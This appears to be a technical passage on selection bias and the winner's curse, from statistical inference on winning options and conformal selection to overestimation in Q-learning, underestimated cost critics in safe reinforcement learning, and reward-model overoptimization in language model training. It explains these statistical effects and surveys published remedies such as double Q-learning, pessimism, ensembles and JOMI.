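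One weakness is that the site-level standard errors no longer exist, so Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct them under restrictive assumptions. Still, the case is a reason not to blame every disappointment on selection. A selection rule that often produces a biased winner can produce a clear winner on a particular occasion, and the size of the correction depends on that occasion's data.

### Three guarantees and their widths

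The methods so far promise different things. For normal estimates and 95% intervals, they compare as follows:

| Guarantee | What it promises | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | All the options' intervals cover at once, with 95% probability | With Bonferroni, ±2.24 standard errors for 2 options, ±2.81 for 10 and ±3.29 for 50, however clear the winner is |
| Conditional on the winner | Whichever option wins, its interval covers in 95% of the trials that it wins | Close to ±1.96 for a clear winner, without limit near a tie |
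| Average over winners | The winner's interval covers in 95% of all trials | With the hybrid method, at most slightly wider than simultaneous intervals |

Simultaneous coverage implies average coverage, because the winner is one of the options. Conditional coverage also implies average coverage, since a rate that holds for each winner holds on average across winners. However, simultaneous intervals can fall below their nominal coverage when particular options win. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulate an experiment in which one option has a true value of 4, the others are worth zero and the standard error is 1. Nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals cover the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall. When the wrong option wins, they cover it only 81.1% of the time, and ordinary 90% intervals never cover it.

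Neufeld and colleagues take this as an argument for conditional coverage. A policymaker who uses Bonferroni intervals is most likely to be misled about a program's value after picking the wrong program, so the two mistakes tend to occur together. The researchers acknowledge that conditional coverage is a stricter goal and can leave almost no power to detect anything.

The second application in *Inference on Winners* selects neighborhoods with high estimated economic mobility in 50 American commuting zones. It then estimates how many percentile points the selected neighborhoods add to a child's later position in the income distribution, compared with the neighborhoods where families with housing vouchers lived.

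| Method | Average estimated gain | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.25 points | 1.13 points |
| Hybrid | 10.27 points | 3.58 points |
| Conditional | 8.19 points | 21.46 points |

The estimated average gain is well above zero under all three methods, but the conditional intervals are six times as wide as the hybrid ones. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless the user specifically needs conditional guarantees. They also test a common form of Bayesian shrinkage, which assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. In simulations, its intervals covered the true effect between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone, and coverage was worse where the normal distribution fitted poorly.

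Average coverage seems to be the natural goal for the developer with a monthly budget, since the bill is the total cost of calls to all the models. Conditional coverage matters more when the developer asks about one model, for instance whether to keep it in the pool. If the router rarely calls a model, that model's bounds can miss very often without much effect on the average.

Zrnic and Fithian look for narrower intervals with the average guarantee. Simultaneous intervals correct as much for an option that is very unlikely to win as for a close rival. Their "zoom correction" gives each option a margin of at least half the distance by which it trails the best one. Options far behind get margins so wide that they use almost none of the 5% chance of error, which leaves nearly all of it for the close contenders. The method doesn't require normally distributed errors, works when the errors depend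 on each other in unknown ways, and has no settings to tune.

For ten options with normal errors, the margin around the best one is 2.81 standard errors if all ten have equal true values, the same as with Bonferroni. If one option's true value leads the rest by 8 standard errors, the margin shrinks to 1.97, almost the ordinary 1.96, but a lead of 5 doesn't reduce it. Since the true values are unknown, the method checks which ones are compatible with the data. The resulting interval is shorter above the winner's estimate than below it, so the side that guards against overestimation is the last to shrink.

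### Which error the decision maker cares about

A correction can improve the winner's estimated value without improving the choice of winner. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two kinds of winner's curse. Suppose a company tests two versions of a web page and picks the one with the higher estimate, 12. Its true value is 9, and the other version's true value is 10. The selective winner's curse is the estimate minus the true value of the selected version, 12 − 9 = 3. The global winner's curse is the estimate minus the true value of the best version, 12 − 10 = 2. The difference between the two curses, 1, is the regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong version. The two curses always differ by the regret, so for a given choice, changing the estimate changes both curses by the same amount and leaves the regret unchanged.

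Berman and colleagues simulate experiments in which the true difference between the treatments ranges from zero to 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes. They also vary the number of treatments and use data modeled on an online testing platform. No method is best in every setting. When the treatments are similar, cross-fitting has the least bias. It selects a winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, so the errors that helped the winner don't affect the estimate. The uncorrected estimate does best when the difference is large. They also recommend it for minimizing regret, because it uses all the data to pick the winner.

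Choosing a site with half of the data and estimating its effect with the other half removes the selection bias from the estimate, but it also leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations in *Inference on Winners*, it lowers the average true effect of the chosen site by over 25%.

Berman and colleagues find that resampling methods, which imitate the selection on artificial copies of the data, are sensitive to their settings. They also find that the hybrid intervals of *Inference on Winners* are too wide. Their own procedure first tests whether the treatments differ clearly, then sets its critical values based on the result. It reached its nominal coverage in all their simulations, though the theory guarantees this only for large samples.

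### Policies that choose case by case

Most of these corrections assume that each option's estimate is right on average. That assumption is reasonable for a trial that compares a few treatments and then gives everyone the same one. A policy that chooses separately for each case needs predictions from a model, and a model can be consistently wrong about some kinds of cases.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that report gains from a data-driven policy. All but two estimated the policy's value with a model that predicts the outcomes of actions nobody took. Papers that defended this approach usually gave at least one of four reasons: the model was accurate and stable on new data, the historical actions were random, the model family was flexible enough to include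 the truth, or the researchers had trained separate models to choose the policy and to value it.

Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which all four hold and the reported gain is still arbitrarily far from the truth. The cause is regularization, which pulls a model's predictions toward a default value where data are scarce. Suppose that refugees from a small group have a 20% chance of finding work in any city. City A has received many of them, so a model predicts 20% there. City B has received few, so regularization pulls the prediction up toward the city's overall employment rate, to 35%. A policy based on these predictions sends the group to city B. A second model, trained on the other half of the data, also has few such cases from city B, so it has the same error and yields an estimated gain of 15 percentage points that doesn't exist. Splitting the data makes the random errors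 of the two models independent, but it doesn't remove the systematic error they share.

Bastani and colleagues' main experiment concerns algorithms that assign refugees to cities, for which published studies report employment gains of 22% to 75%. They built a synthetic population that closely resembles the one in an influential study, but in which no assignment can do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, and a more elaborate version with resampling also gave large and stable estimates.

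The experiment shows only that the method would have reported gains of that size anyway, so the published gains could still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique privately, the influential study's team produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues say these estimates rigorously establish gains.

Such model-free estimates use inverse probability weighting. The analyst keeps only the historical cases in which the old policy took the action that the new policy would take, and weights each case by the inverse of the old policy's probability of taking that action. The estimate uses observed outcomes, so prediction errors don't bias it, provided that the analyst chose the new policy using other data. But the old policy must have been partly random, with known probabilities, and the estimates become very noisy when there are many actions.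 If past assignments were spread evenly over ten cities, only about one case in ten is usable.

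## Learning agents that exploit errors in their own estimates

In the examples so far, an optimistic estimate affects only the current choice. An agent that learns by trial and reward also trains new estimates on its old ones, so one optimistic error can spread to many decisions.

### Overestimated rewards in Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the stored value toward

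r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Taking the maximum favors actions whose values are too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for n equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is on average too high by

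c = ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

With five actions and ε = 0.3, the maximum is too high by c = 0.2 on average, even though each estimate is right on average. If γ is 0.9, the update adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the value of the action that led to that state. That value then enters the maximum one step earlier, along with fresh errors. If every state has five such actions, the overestimate grows until it settles at 0.18 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8, nine times the error in a single maximum.

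A uniform overestimate wouldn't change which action ranks first, so Thrun and Schwartz looked at a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Values should rise as the agent gets closer, because each step back from the goal multiplies the value by γ, but the overestimate c raises the value at each of those steps. In their worst case, learning should fail when γ is above 1/(1 + c), or 0.83 in this example, because the second-to-last action on the path then has a higher value than the action that reaches the goal.

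Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot with five actions to find a goal. Learning with the best of their predictors failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried. With one of the weaker predictors, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. They expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small in games with few good moves. This matches the earlier finding that a router's lowest bound is least reliable when its models cost about the same.

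*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulates a roulette player who can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost all of the bets lose 5.3 cents on average, so the best action is to walk away, which is worth zero. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated every action, it valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced these estimates to about $9.60. The estimates are similar across bets because every bet returns the player to the same table, and most of a bet's estimated value comes from the inflated maximum over the next round's bets.

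### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, like cross-fitting, uses separate data for choosing an action and for valuing it. In double Q-learning, the agent keeps two tables of values, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update A, it picks the next action with the best value in A but uses that action's value from B. The two tables are updated from different experiences, but the agent can still use both to choose its actions.

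Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and each table's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two estimates in one table averages 1.20, which is above the best action's value of 1. If table A picks the action and table B values it, the average is 0.76, because A picks the worse action 24% of the time. This is the correct average value for the actions A picks, but it is lower than the value of the best action. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average if the estimates in both tables are unbiased, and that it is too low whenever there is some chance of picking a worse action. In the roulette game, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation.

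Large problems require a neural network instead of a table. The standard network version of Q-learning also overestimates. A later variant, Double DQN, takes its second estimate from an older copy of the same network, which only partly removes the bias. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) adapts van Hasselt's algorithm more fully, and on 57 Atari games the resulting algorithm overestimates less than Double DQN and scores better in aggregate. Like the two models in the refugee example, two networks can still share a systematic error even if they train on separate data.

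### Underestimated costs

The same calculation applies to costs, with the signs reversed. If five actions have equal true costs and errors between −0.3 and 0.3, the lowest estimate is on average 0.2 too low. An agent that trains its cost estimates on this minimum passes the error back from state to state, as Q-learning does with rewards.

The goal in safe reinforcement learning is usually to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose average total cost is under a limit. A network called a cost critic predicts the total cost still to come. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, point out that its errors matter more than errors in the predicted reward, which do little harm as long as they leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. The agent compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit, so predictions that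 are all too low by the same amount can make an unsafe policy look safe.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this error in two established algorithms by comparing the critics' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were consistently and significantly too low during training. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, these algorithms shift it toward actions with low predicted costs. This favors actions whose costs the critic underestimates, some of which also have high expected rewards.

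The MICE method stores recently visited states that incurred a cost. When the agent enters a state similar to the stored ones, MICE adds an extra cost to the critic's training target. The extra cost depends on the state's similarity to the ten nearest stored states and on a weight that rises when the critic's predictions are below the costs observed in recent runs and falls when they are above.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In four of them, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, or drive in circles without crossing a boundary. In the other four, it must run in a straight line under a speed limit. They mainly compared MICE with four other algorithms, PID Lagrangian, CUP, Saute and Simmer. On the running tasks, the average cost under MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. Saute and one version of Simmer were about as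 safe there but earned less reward. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the limit much less than the other methods, with similar or better rewards. The paper presents these results as learning curves over six runs and gives no violation rates, so the improvement is hard to quantify. "Zero violations" means only that the average cost of an episode stayed under 25, and individual episodes may have exceeded that.

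In one test, Gao and colleagues replaced the learned extra cost in MICE with a simple safety margin, a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They take this as evidence that MICE works by raising the estimates in the right places, not just by making the agent more cautious everywhere.

Gao and colleagues also tried training two cost critics and using the higher prediction, a technique adapted from the TD3 algorithm. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, as expected when there are many actions to choose from. With ten equally costly actions and independent normal errors, taking the higher of two predictions for each action reduces the average underestimate only from 1.54 standard deviations to about 0.7. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, which makes a second critic less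 useful than this calculation assumes.

### What trying an action corrects

MICE can adjust its extra cost because the agent keeps acting and observing the costs of its actions. Selection bias is less persistent in this setting because the agent tests the estimates it selects.

Suppose an action costs 12 cents but the agent estimates 3, and the agent knows that the alternative costs 8 cents. The agent treats its initial estimate as one observation and averages in each new bill. After one try the estimate is (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5 cents, still below 8, so the agent tries the action again. The estimate is then (3 + 12 + 12) / 3 = 9 cents, and the agent switches to the alternative. The two tries cost 8 cents more than choosing the alternative both times would have.

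An overestimate of cost can last indefinitely. If an action costs 6 cents but the agent estimates 12, the agent keeps choosing an 8-cent alternative, pays 2 cents too much every time, and never sees a bill that would correct the estimate. So an agent that picks the lowest estimate and learns from the result tends to correct its underestimates of cost and keep its overestimates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) describes the same process for rewards. An agent that overestimates the reward of an unfamiliar action tries it, collects data and corrects the estimate, so the error can even encourage useful exploration.

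The correction works only if the agent observes the cost and meets similar cases again. The developer with the monthly budget sees the bill after every call, but the next task may be of a different kind. If the developer sets the bounds from 99 calibration tasks and never updates them, seeing the bills does not correct the errors. Some failures are also too harmful to learn about by experience. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study robots whose only safety signal is whether they have just failed catastrophically, and acknowledge that such a robot must fail a few times to learn anything about safety.

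Feedback can also be slow to correct these errors. The roulette player observed the payout of every bet and still valued the bets at over $20 after 100,000 rounds, because each update combined one real payout with the player's inflated estimate of future payouts. Thrun and Schwartz suggested replacing part of that estimate with the rewards the agent later receives.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

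Hospitals, car makers and others who can't let an untrained agent experiment may train it on past records instead. The agent still looks for actions with high estimated rewards or low estimated costs, but it can't try them out. If an action looks good only because of an error in the estimate, nothing in the data will correct the mistake.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated one-legged robot. They used one learning algorithm to train an agent that collected data, and then to train another agent on that data alone. They tried three datasets:

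- a million steps from an agent that acted with a lot of added randomness, to cover many states and actions
- the data that an agent collected while it was learning, with the other agent learning from the same data at the same time
- a million steps from a trained expert

In all three cases, the agent that couldn't act for itself did much worse than the one that had collected the data. The second case is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and learned from identical data. The only relevant difference was that one agent's own policy had generated the data, so its errors led to new evidence about the actions it overrated. When the other agent learned from the expert's data, it soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

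Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, BCQ, restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data. A generative model proposes actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. In all their tasks, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. When they allowed larger adjustments on the expert's data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

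### Pessimism

Another approach, called pessimism, keeps every action available but ranks the actions by a cautious bound on their value. The agent picks the action with the highest lower bound on reward, or the lowest upper bound on cost.

The argument for pessimism is short. Write m(a) for the expected cost of action a and U(a) for an upper bound on it. Let c be the action with the lowest upper bound and b the action that is truly cheapest. If the bounds hold for all actions at once, then

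m(c) ≤ U(c) ≤ U(b).

The first inequality holds because c's bound is valid, and the second because c has the lowest bound. So c costs at most U(b), and the agent loses at most U(b) − m(b) by not choosing the best action, b. This limit depends only on how well the data cover b, so uncertainty about the other actions doesn't raise it.

Suppose that a well-tested action has an estimated cost of 10 with an error of at most 1, and a rarely tested one has an estimated cost of 7 with an error of at most 6. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate chooses the rarely tested one, which may cost as much as 13. A pessimistic agent compares the upper bounds, 11 and 13, and chooses the well-tested action. It may miss a better action this way, because the rarely tested one may cost only 1, and an agent with fixed data will never find out.

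The theorem's weak point is its condition that the bounds hold for all actions at once. The first inequality requires a valid bound for c, whichever action that turns out to be, and a separate 95% guarantee for each action doesn't provide one. The theorem therefore assumes that the selection problem has already been solved, for example with a Bonferroni correction. Pessimism also has no effect on the choice when all the bounds have equal margins, because the action with the lowest estimate then has the lowest bound. It changes the choice only if the margins reflect how well the data cover each action.

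Bonferroni corrections don't work when there are infinitely many actions, or when the actions are all the texts that a language model could write. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid counting the actions. They study reward models, networks that predict how much people would like a response. The last layer of a reward model turns the response into a list of numbers e, its features, and multiplies them by a list of weights. The method builds a single confidence region that should contain the true weights. If it does, the error for every possible response is at most

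b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

plus a constant, where M summarizes the features of the training data and b sets the size of the region. Responses that differ from the training data get wider bounds. All the bounds hold whenever the one region contains the true weights, so a search over responses can't pick out a bound that fails by itself. The guarantee rests on strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, and on features that capture what people care about.

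Zhang and colleagues also show that penalizing each response separately is needlessly pessimistic. Suppose one response is worth w and another is worth −w, where w is an unknown weight between −1 and 1. Each response could be worth as little as −1, so penalizing them separately values an even mixture of the two at −1. But w can't be −1 and 1 at once, and the mixture is worth 0 whatever w is. Their method therefore looks for the weights that are worst for the policy as a whole.

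Pessimism can also protect an agent that is still collecting data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a safety critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, and they deliberately push its predictions up for actions that the current policy favors. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk is above the safety threshold. In five simulated robot settings, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

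This rule strongly favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If the 100 predictions had independent normal errors, the lowest would be on average 2.51 standard deviations too low, so the deliberate overestimate would have to be larger than that. In practice the candidates come from the same policy, so they and their errors are probably similar, which would weaken the selection effect. The paper's theoretical upper limit on the failure probability depends on the average overestimate across the policy's actions, which doesn't guarantee that the prediction for the selected action is high enough.

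### Searching for actions on which the models agree

Neural network predictions don't come with error bars, so many pessimistic methods train an ensemble of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Where their predictions differ, the method assumes uncertainty and applies a penalty. The agent can exploit this uncertainty estimate too, by looking for actions on which the predictions happen to agree.

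Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They gave an agent the expert's million steps and trained it only to minimize the standard deviation of the value estimates across an ensemble of four or ten networks. If this disagreement measured uncertainty perfectly, the agent would imitate the expert, since the data contain only the expert's actions. With both ensembles, the agent still took actions that the expert had not taken, and it performed worse than BCQ. The ensembles did keep the value estimates from diverging, and the ensemble of ten measured uncertainty more accurately than the ensemble of four.

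Chance alone can produce agreement in a small ensemble. Suppose four networks give independent normal predictions for an action that none of them has seen. In about 2% of cases, the standard deviation of the four predictions is less than a quarter of its true value. An agent that searches 100 such actions therefore has an 87% chance of finding one that looks at least four times as certain as it should. With ten networks, this 87% chance falls to about 0.5%.

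A larger ensemble doesn't help with errors that the networks share. Networks with the same design and data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their predictions agree. Their disagreement measures only the uncertainty that comes from the random starting point, and an agent that minimizes it will tend to find actions for which the remaining uncertainty is large.

### Goodhart's law and reward models

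Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers often encounter this when they train language models on human preferences. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. The score keeps rising, but after a while people's satisfaction starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. The reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains, so nothing corrects scores that are too high.

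In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses in place of human judges. In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the labels were wrong, which is about how often human judges disagree. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

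The experiments used two methods to find high-scoring responses. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. PPO changes the language model itself in many small steps so that it produces higher-scoring responses.

With best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing disagreement both prevented overoptimization. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average failed with noisy labels, since one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on how far the language model's response probabilities moved from their starting values. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20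 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model in the ensemble doesn't overrate the response. If each of five models independently overrated half of all responses, all five would overrate about 3% of them. That is around 390 responses out of 12,500, and the search favors these. Real reward models that learn from the same labels probably share more errors than that. Ensembles also need more memory because PPO has to keep every reward model loaded. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues used a single model with a confidence region. They report that their method reduced overoptimization on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset.

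Goodhart's law covers two processes that need different remedies. In one, the agent chooses among options like those in the past data and tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated because of noise, as with the ten equally costly models earlier. Past data show how large such errors usually are, so a bound can allow for them if its margin accounts for the selection.

In the other process, optimization pushes the agent into a region where nobody has tested the estimate. Suppose a robot's true cost at speed v is v², and all the data come from speeds between 1 and 2. A straight line fits these data well, and adding a small margin gives a cost bound of 3v − 2. At speed 1.5, the bound is 2.5 and the true cost is 2.25. The bound holds whichever speed the robot selects between 1 and 2. But if faster running earns more reward, the robot may try a speed of 5, where the bound is 13 and the true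 cost is 25.

Neither more data from speeds between 1 and 2 nor a correction for the number of options would reveal this problem. A bound can cover the new region only under an assumption about how the estimate behaves there, such as the fixed features in Zhang and colleagues' method. Otherwise, the developer must collect data from the region or keep the policy out of it. BCQ keeps the policy out by restricting its actions, and the penalty in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiment discourages large changes to the policy. A later section covers limits on policy change that come from calibration data.

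Coste and colleagues' results for their two search methods fit this distinction, although they didn't test it directly. Their reward models were trained on responses from the same language model that supplied the best-of-n samples, so best-of-n mostly exploited noise in the scores of familiar kinds of responses. PPO changed the language model and could move it toward responses unlike any in the training data. This may be why the ensemble was enough for best-of-n but needed an extra penalty with PPO.

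### An ensemble bound on cost

Guo and colleagues apply both kinds of remedy to costs in their work on learning from fixed data. Four critics predict the total cost, and the bound is their average plus twice their standard deviation. At each training step, the algorithm improves the reward if this bound is well below the cost limit and reduces the cost if it is well above. In between, it combines the two goals so that progress on one harms the other as little as possible. A generative model also learns which actions occur in the data, and a penalty keeps the policy close to those actions.

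The experiments use four simulated robots that must run under a speed limit. Guo and colleagues compare their method with plain imitation of the data and five safe-learning algorithms, including BCQ-Lag, a version of BCQ that adds a penalty for costs. The table gives the cost per episode, scaled so that anything below 1 is within the limit.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
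| Imitation | 4.36 | 19.04 | 12.14 | 5.38 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8.40 | 63.94 | 14.92 | 0.07 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.00 | 104.45 | 124.05 | 0.80 |
| CDT | 6.04 | 3.65 | 1.12 | 1.95 |
| CPQ | 0.00 | 14.70 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| COptiDICE | 11.41 | 0.00 | 7.84 | 2.34 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Only Guo and colleagues' method stays within the limit on all four tasks. The next best, CPQ, stays within it on three, but on two of those it earns almost no reward or less than the worst episode in the data. Guo and colleagues' policies score between 0.68 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the best episode in the data. Their method also stays within the limit when they raise the limit from 10 to 20 and 30.

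These results are good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence for the ensemble bound. The training also raises the cost predictions for the policy's own actions, and the penalty for leaving the data may be enough to keep the policy away from the worst errors. The ablation studies vary the cost limit and the strength of that penalty, so they don't isolate the effect of the bound. The table reports costs but not how often the true cost exceeds the ensemble's bound, which can happen often even when a policy stays under its limit. Two standard deviations across four networks also don't correspond to any guaranteed failure rate.

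## Coverage for the cases that were selected

Drug researchers often train a model on compounds that a laboratory has already tested, use it to predict the activity of thousands of untested ones, and test only the most promising. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tried this on a collection of compounds screened against HIV, about 3% of which are active. Every compound got a conformal prediction set that contained either both "active" and "inactive" or "active" alone, and they selected the compounds with "active" alone. More than 35% of the selected compounds were inactive at a nominal miss rate of 1%, and about 80% were inactive at a nominal rate of 10%.

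Over all compounds, the sets missed the true label almost exactly as often as stated. Lowering the nominal miss rate α doesn't solve the problem, because it also shrinks the selection. At each level, the share of compounds whose set contained only "active" was about equal to α, so the earlier ceiling on the miss rate among selected cases, α / P(selected), was close to 100%. At the 10% level, at least 70% of the selected compounds had to be inactive, because about 10% of all compounds were selected and only 3% are active.

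Researchers can either change how they pick, so that fewer picks are false, or keep the picks and recalibrate the prediction sets for them.

### Limiting the share of false picks

Jin and Candès take the first approach with conformal selection. The user sets a threshold that each outcome should exceed, and the method returns a list of selected cases. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected cases whose outcomes don't exceed the threshold. The share counts as zero when no cases are selected.

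The developer could use it to find tasks on which a call to the small model will cost less than 20 cents. Suppose there are 99 calibration calls to that model and a batch of m new tasks. With the score that Jin and Candès recommend, the steps are:

1. For each new task, count the calibration calls that cost 20 cents or more although their predicted cost was no higher than the new task's. Add one and divide by 100. If there were two such calls, the result is 3%. This number is the task's conformal p-value.
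2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k / m, where q is the tolerated share of false picks.
3. Pick the k tasks with the smallest p-values.

With ten tasks and q = 20%, the limits in the second step are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and so on. If the four lowest p-values are 1%, 3%, 5% and 12%, and the other six are above 30%, the method picks the three tasks with the lowest p-values. The last two steps are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once.

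The chance that a call both goes over budget and has a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%. This is weaker than the usual guarantee for a p-value, because more than 5% of the calls that go over budget can have a p-value that low. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% do. They prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. On the HIV data, the rate was almost exactly at the target, and the method found many more active compounds than a Bonferroni correction did.

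Conformal selection does not bound the size of an overrun, so a false pick may cost 21 cents or five dollars. The method also does the selecting itself, so it does not help a developer who already has a router and wants to know how far to trust the router's bounds.

### Calibration cases that the rule would also have selected

Jin and Ren take the second route with JOMI (joint Mondrian conformal inference), which lets the user select cases by almost any rule and then builds a new prediction set for each selected case. The target is selection-conditional coverage, which means that a case's set should contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected that case.

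A simple example is a router that calls its only model when the predicted cost is under 10 cents, and otherwise leaves the task to the developer. The developer drops all calibration calls with predictions of 10 cents or more, and sets the margin from the remaining residuals. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that this works for any rule that treats old and new cases alike and ignores their order. Shuffling the cases that the rule selects doesn't change the probability of the data, because the data are exchangeable, and the rule still selects the same cases, because it ignores order. So all orders of the selected cases remain equally likely, and the new case is equally likely to have any rank among them.

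Many rules do treat old and new cases differently. A developer who runs the 20 cheapest-looking tasks in tonight's batch compares new tasks only with each other. JOMI handles such rules with a swap:

1. Take one selected task and one calibration task, and exchange their places. The calibration task now sits in tonight's batch, and the selected task is part of the calibration data.
2. Run the selection rule again. If it selects the calibration task in its new place, add that task to the reference set.
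3. Repeat this for every calibration task.
4. If the reference set has r members, sort their residuals and take the one of rank ⌈(r + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Add it to the selected task's predicted cost to get the new bound.

To see why this restores the guarantee, suppose we list the n calibration tasks and the selected task, with all their costs, without marking which one is new. Before we account for selection, each of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely to be the new one. For each task, we can check whether the rule would have selected it if it had been the new one. Since the rule did select the new task, we can rule out every task that fails this check, and the others remain equally likely. These remaining tasks are the selected task and the reference set, so the selected task's residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to r + 1.

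The check has to give the same answer however the other n tasks are arranged, which is why the rule must ignore the order of the calibration data. Under this condition, and if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable given the features of the rest of the batch, Jin and Ren prove that

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the outcome | selected) ≤ 1 − α + E[1 / (r + 1)].

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. With 99 cases in the reference set, coverage is at most one percentage point above the nominal level. A randomized version of the method reaches exactly 1 − α, but the resulting set depends partly on a random draw.

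The main practical drawback is that stricter selection leaves a smaller reference set, so the repair requires more calibration data. The usual minimum of 19 cases for a finite 95% bound now applies to the reference set. If the router calls a model on only 5% of tasks, the developer needs about 380 calibration calls to expect 19 in the reference set. A 99% bound would take about 1,980 calls.

Rules that use past outcomes are harder to handle than rules that use only features, because the swap puts the selected task among the calibration data, where the rule needs its still unknown cost. JOMI tries each possible cost, builds the reference set that cost would imply, and keeps the cost if its score is low enough. Jin and Ren give shortcuts for several common rules, including conformal selection, where only two reference sets are possible, one for outcomes above the threshold and one for outcomes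 at or below it. A prediction set built this way can consist of two separate intervals.

### Choosing the lowest cost bounds

Suppose 200 tasks are waiting, and the developer wants to run the small model on the 20 with the lowest cost bounds. All the bounds have the same margin, so the ranking depends only on the predicted costs. If a calibration task replaced one of the selected tasks, it would be among the lowest 20 exactly when its predicted cost was below that of the task originally ranked 21st. All 20 selected tasks therefore share one reference set, which consists of the calibration tasks with predicted costs below that of the 21st task.

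This is roughly a tenth of the calibration tasks. If the developer has 999 of them and 99 fall below the cutoff, the new margin is the 95th smallest of those 99 residuals. If the developer had only 99 calibration tasks in total, about ten would fall below the cutoff, and the bound would be infinite.

In the earlier normal example, the error has equal parts of model error and outcome noise. If a router calls a single model only when its bound is in the lowest tenth, calibrating on the past tasks with the lowest tenth of bounds raises the margin from 2.33 to about 3.56 and lowers the miss rate from about 29% to 5%.

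A router that picks the model with the lowest bound can use the same approach. The reference set for the small model contains the calibration tasks on which the small model would also have had the lowest bound. This simple version requires margins from separate data, because if the same calibration costs also set the margins, a swap can change which model has the lowest bound. With ten equally costly models, the margin becomes about 3.46, slightly less than the 3.64 of the Bonferroni correction. The difference is much larger when the residuals are pure outcome noise. The reference set then looks like any other sample of past calls, so the margin stays at 2.33, while Bonferroni still gives 3.64.

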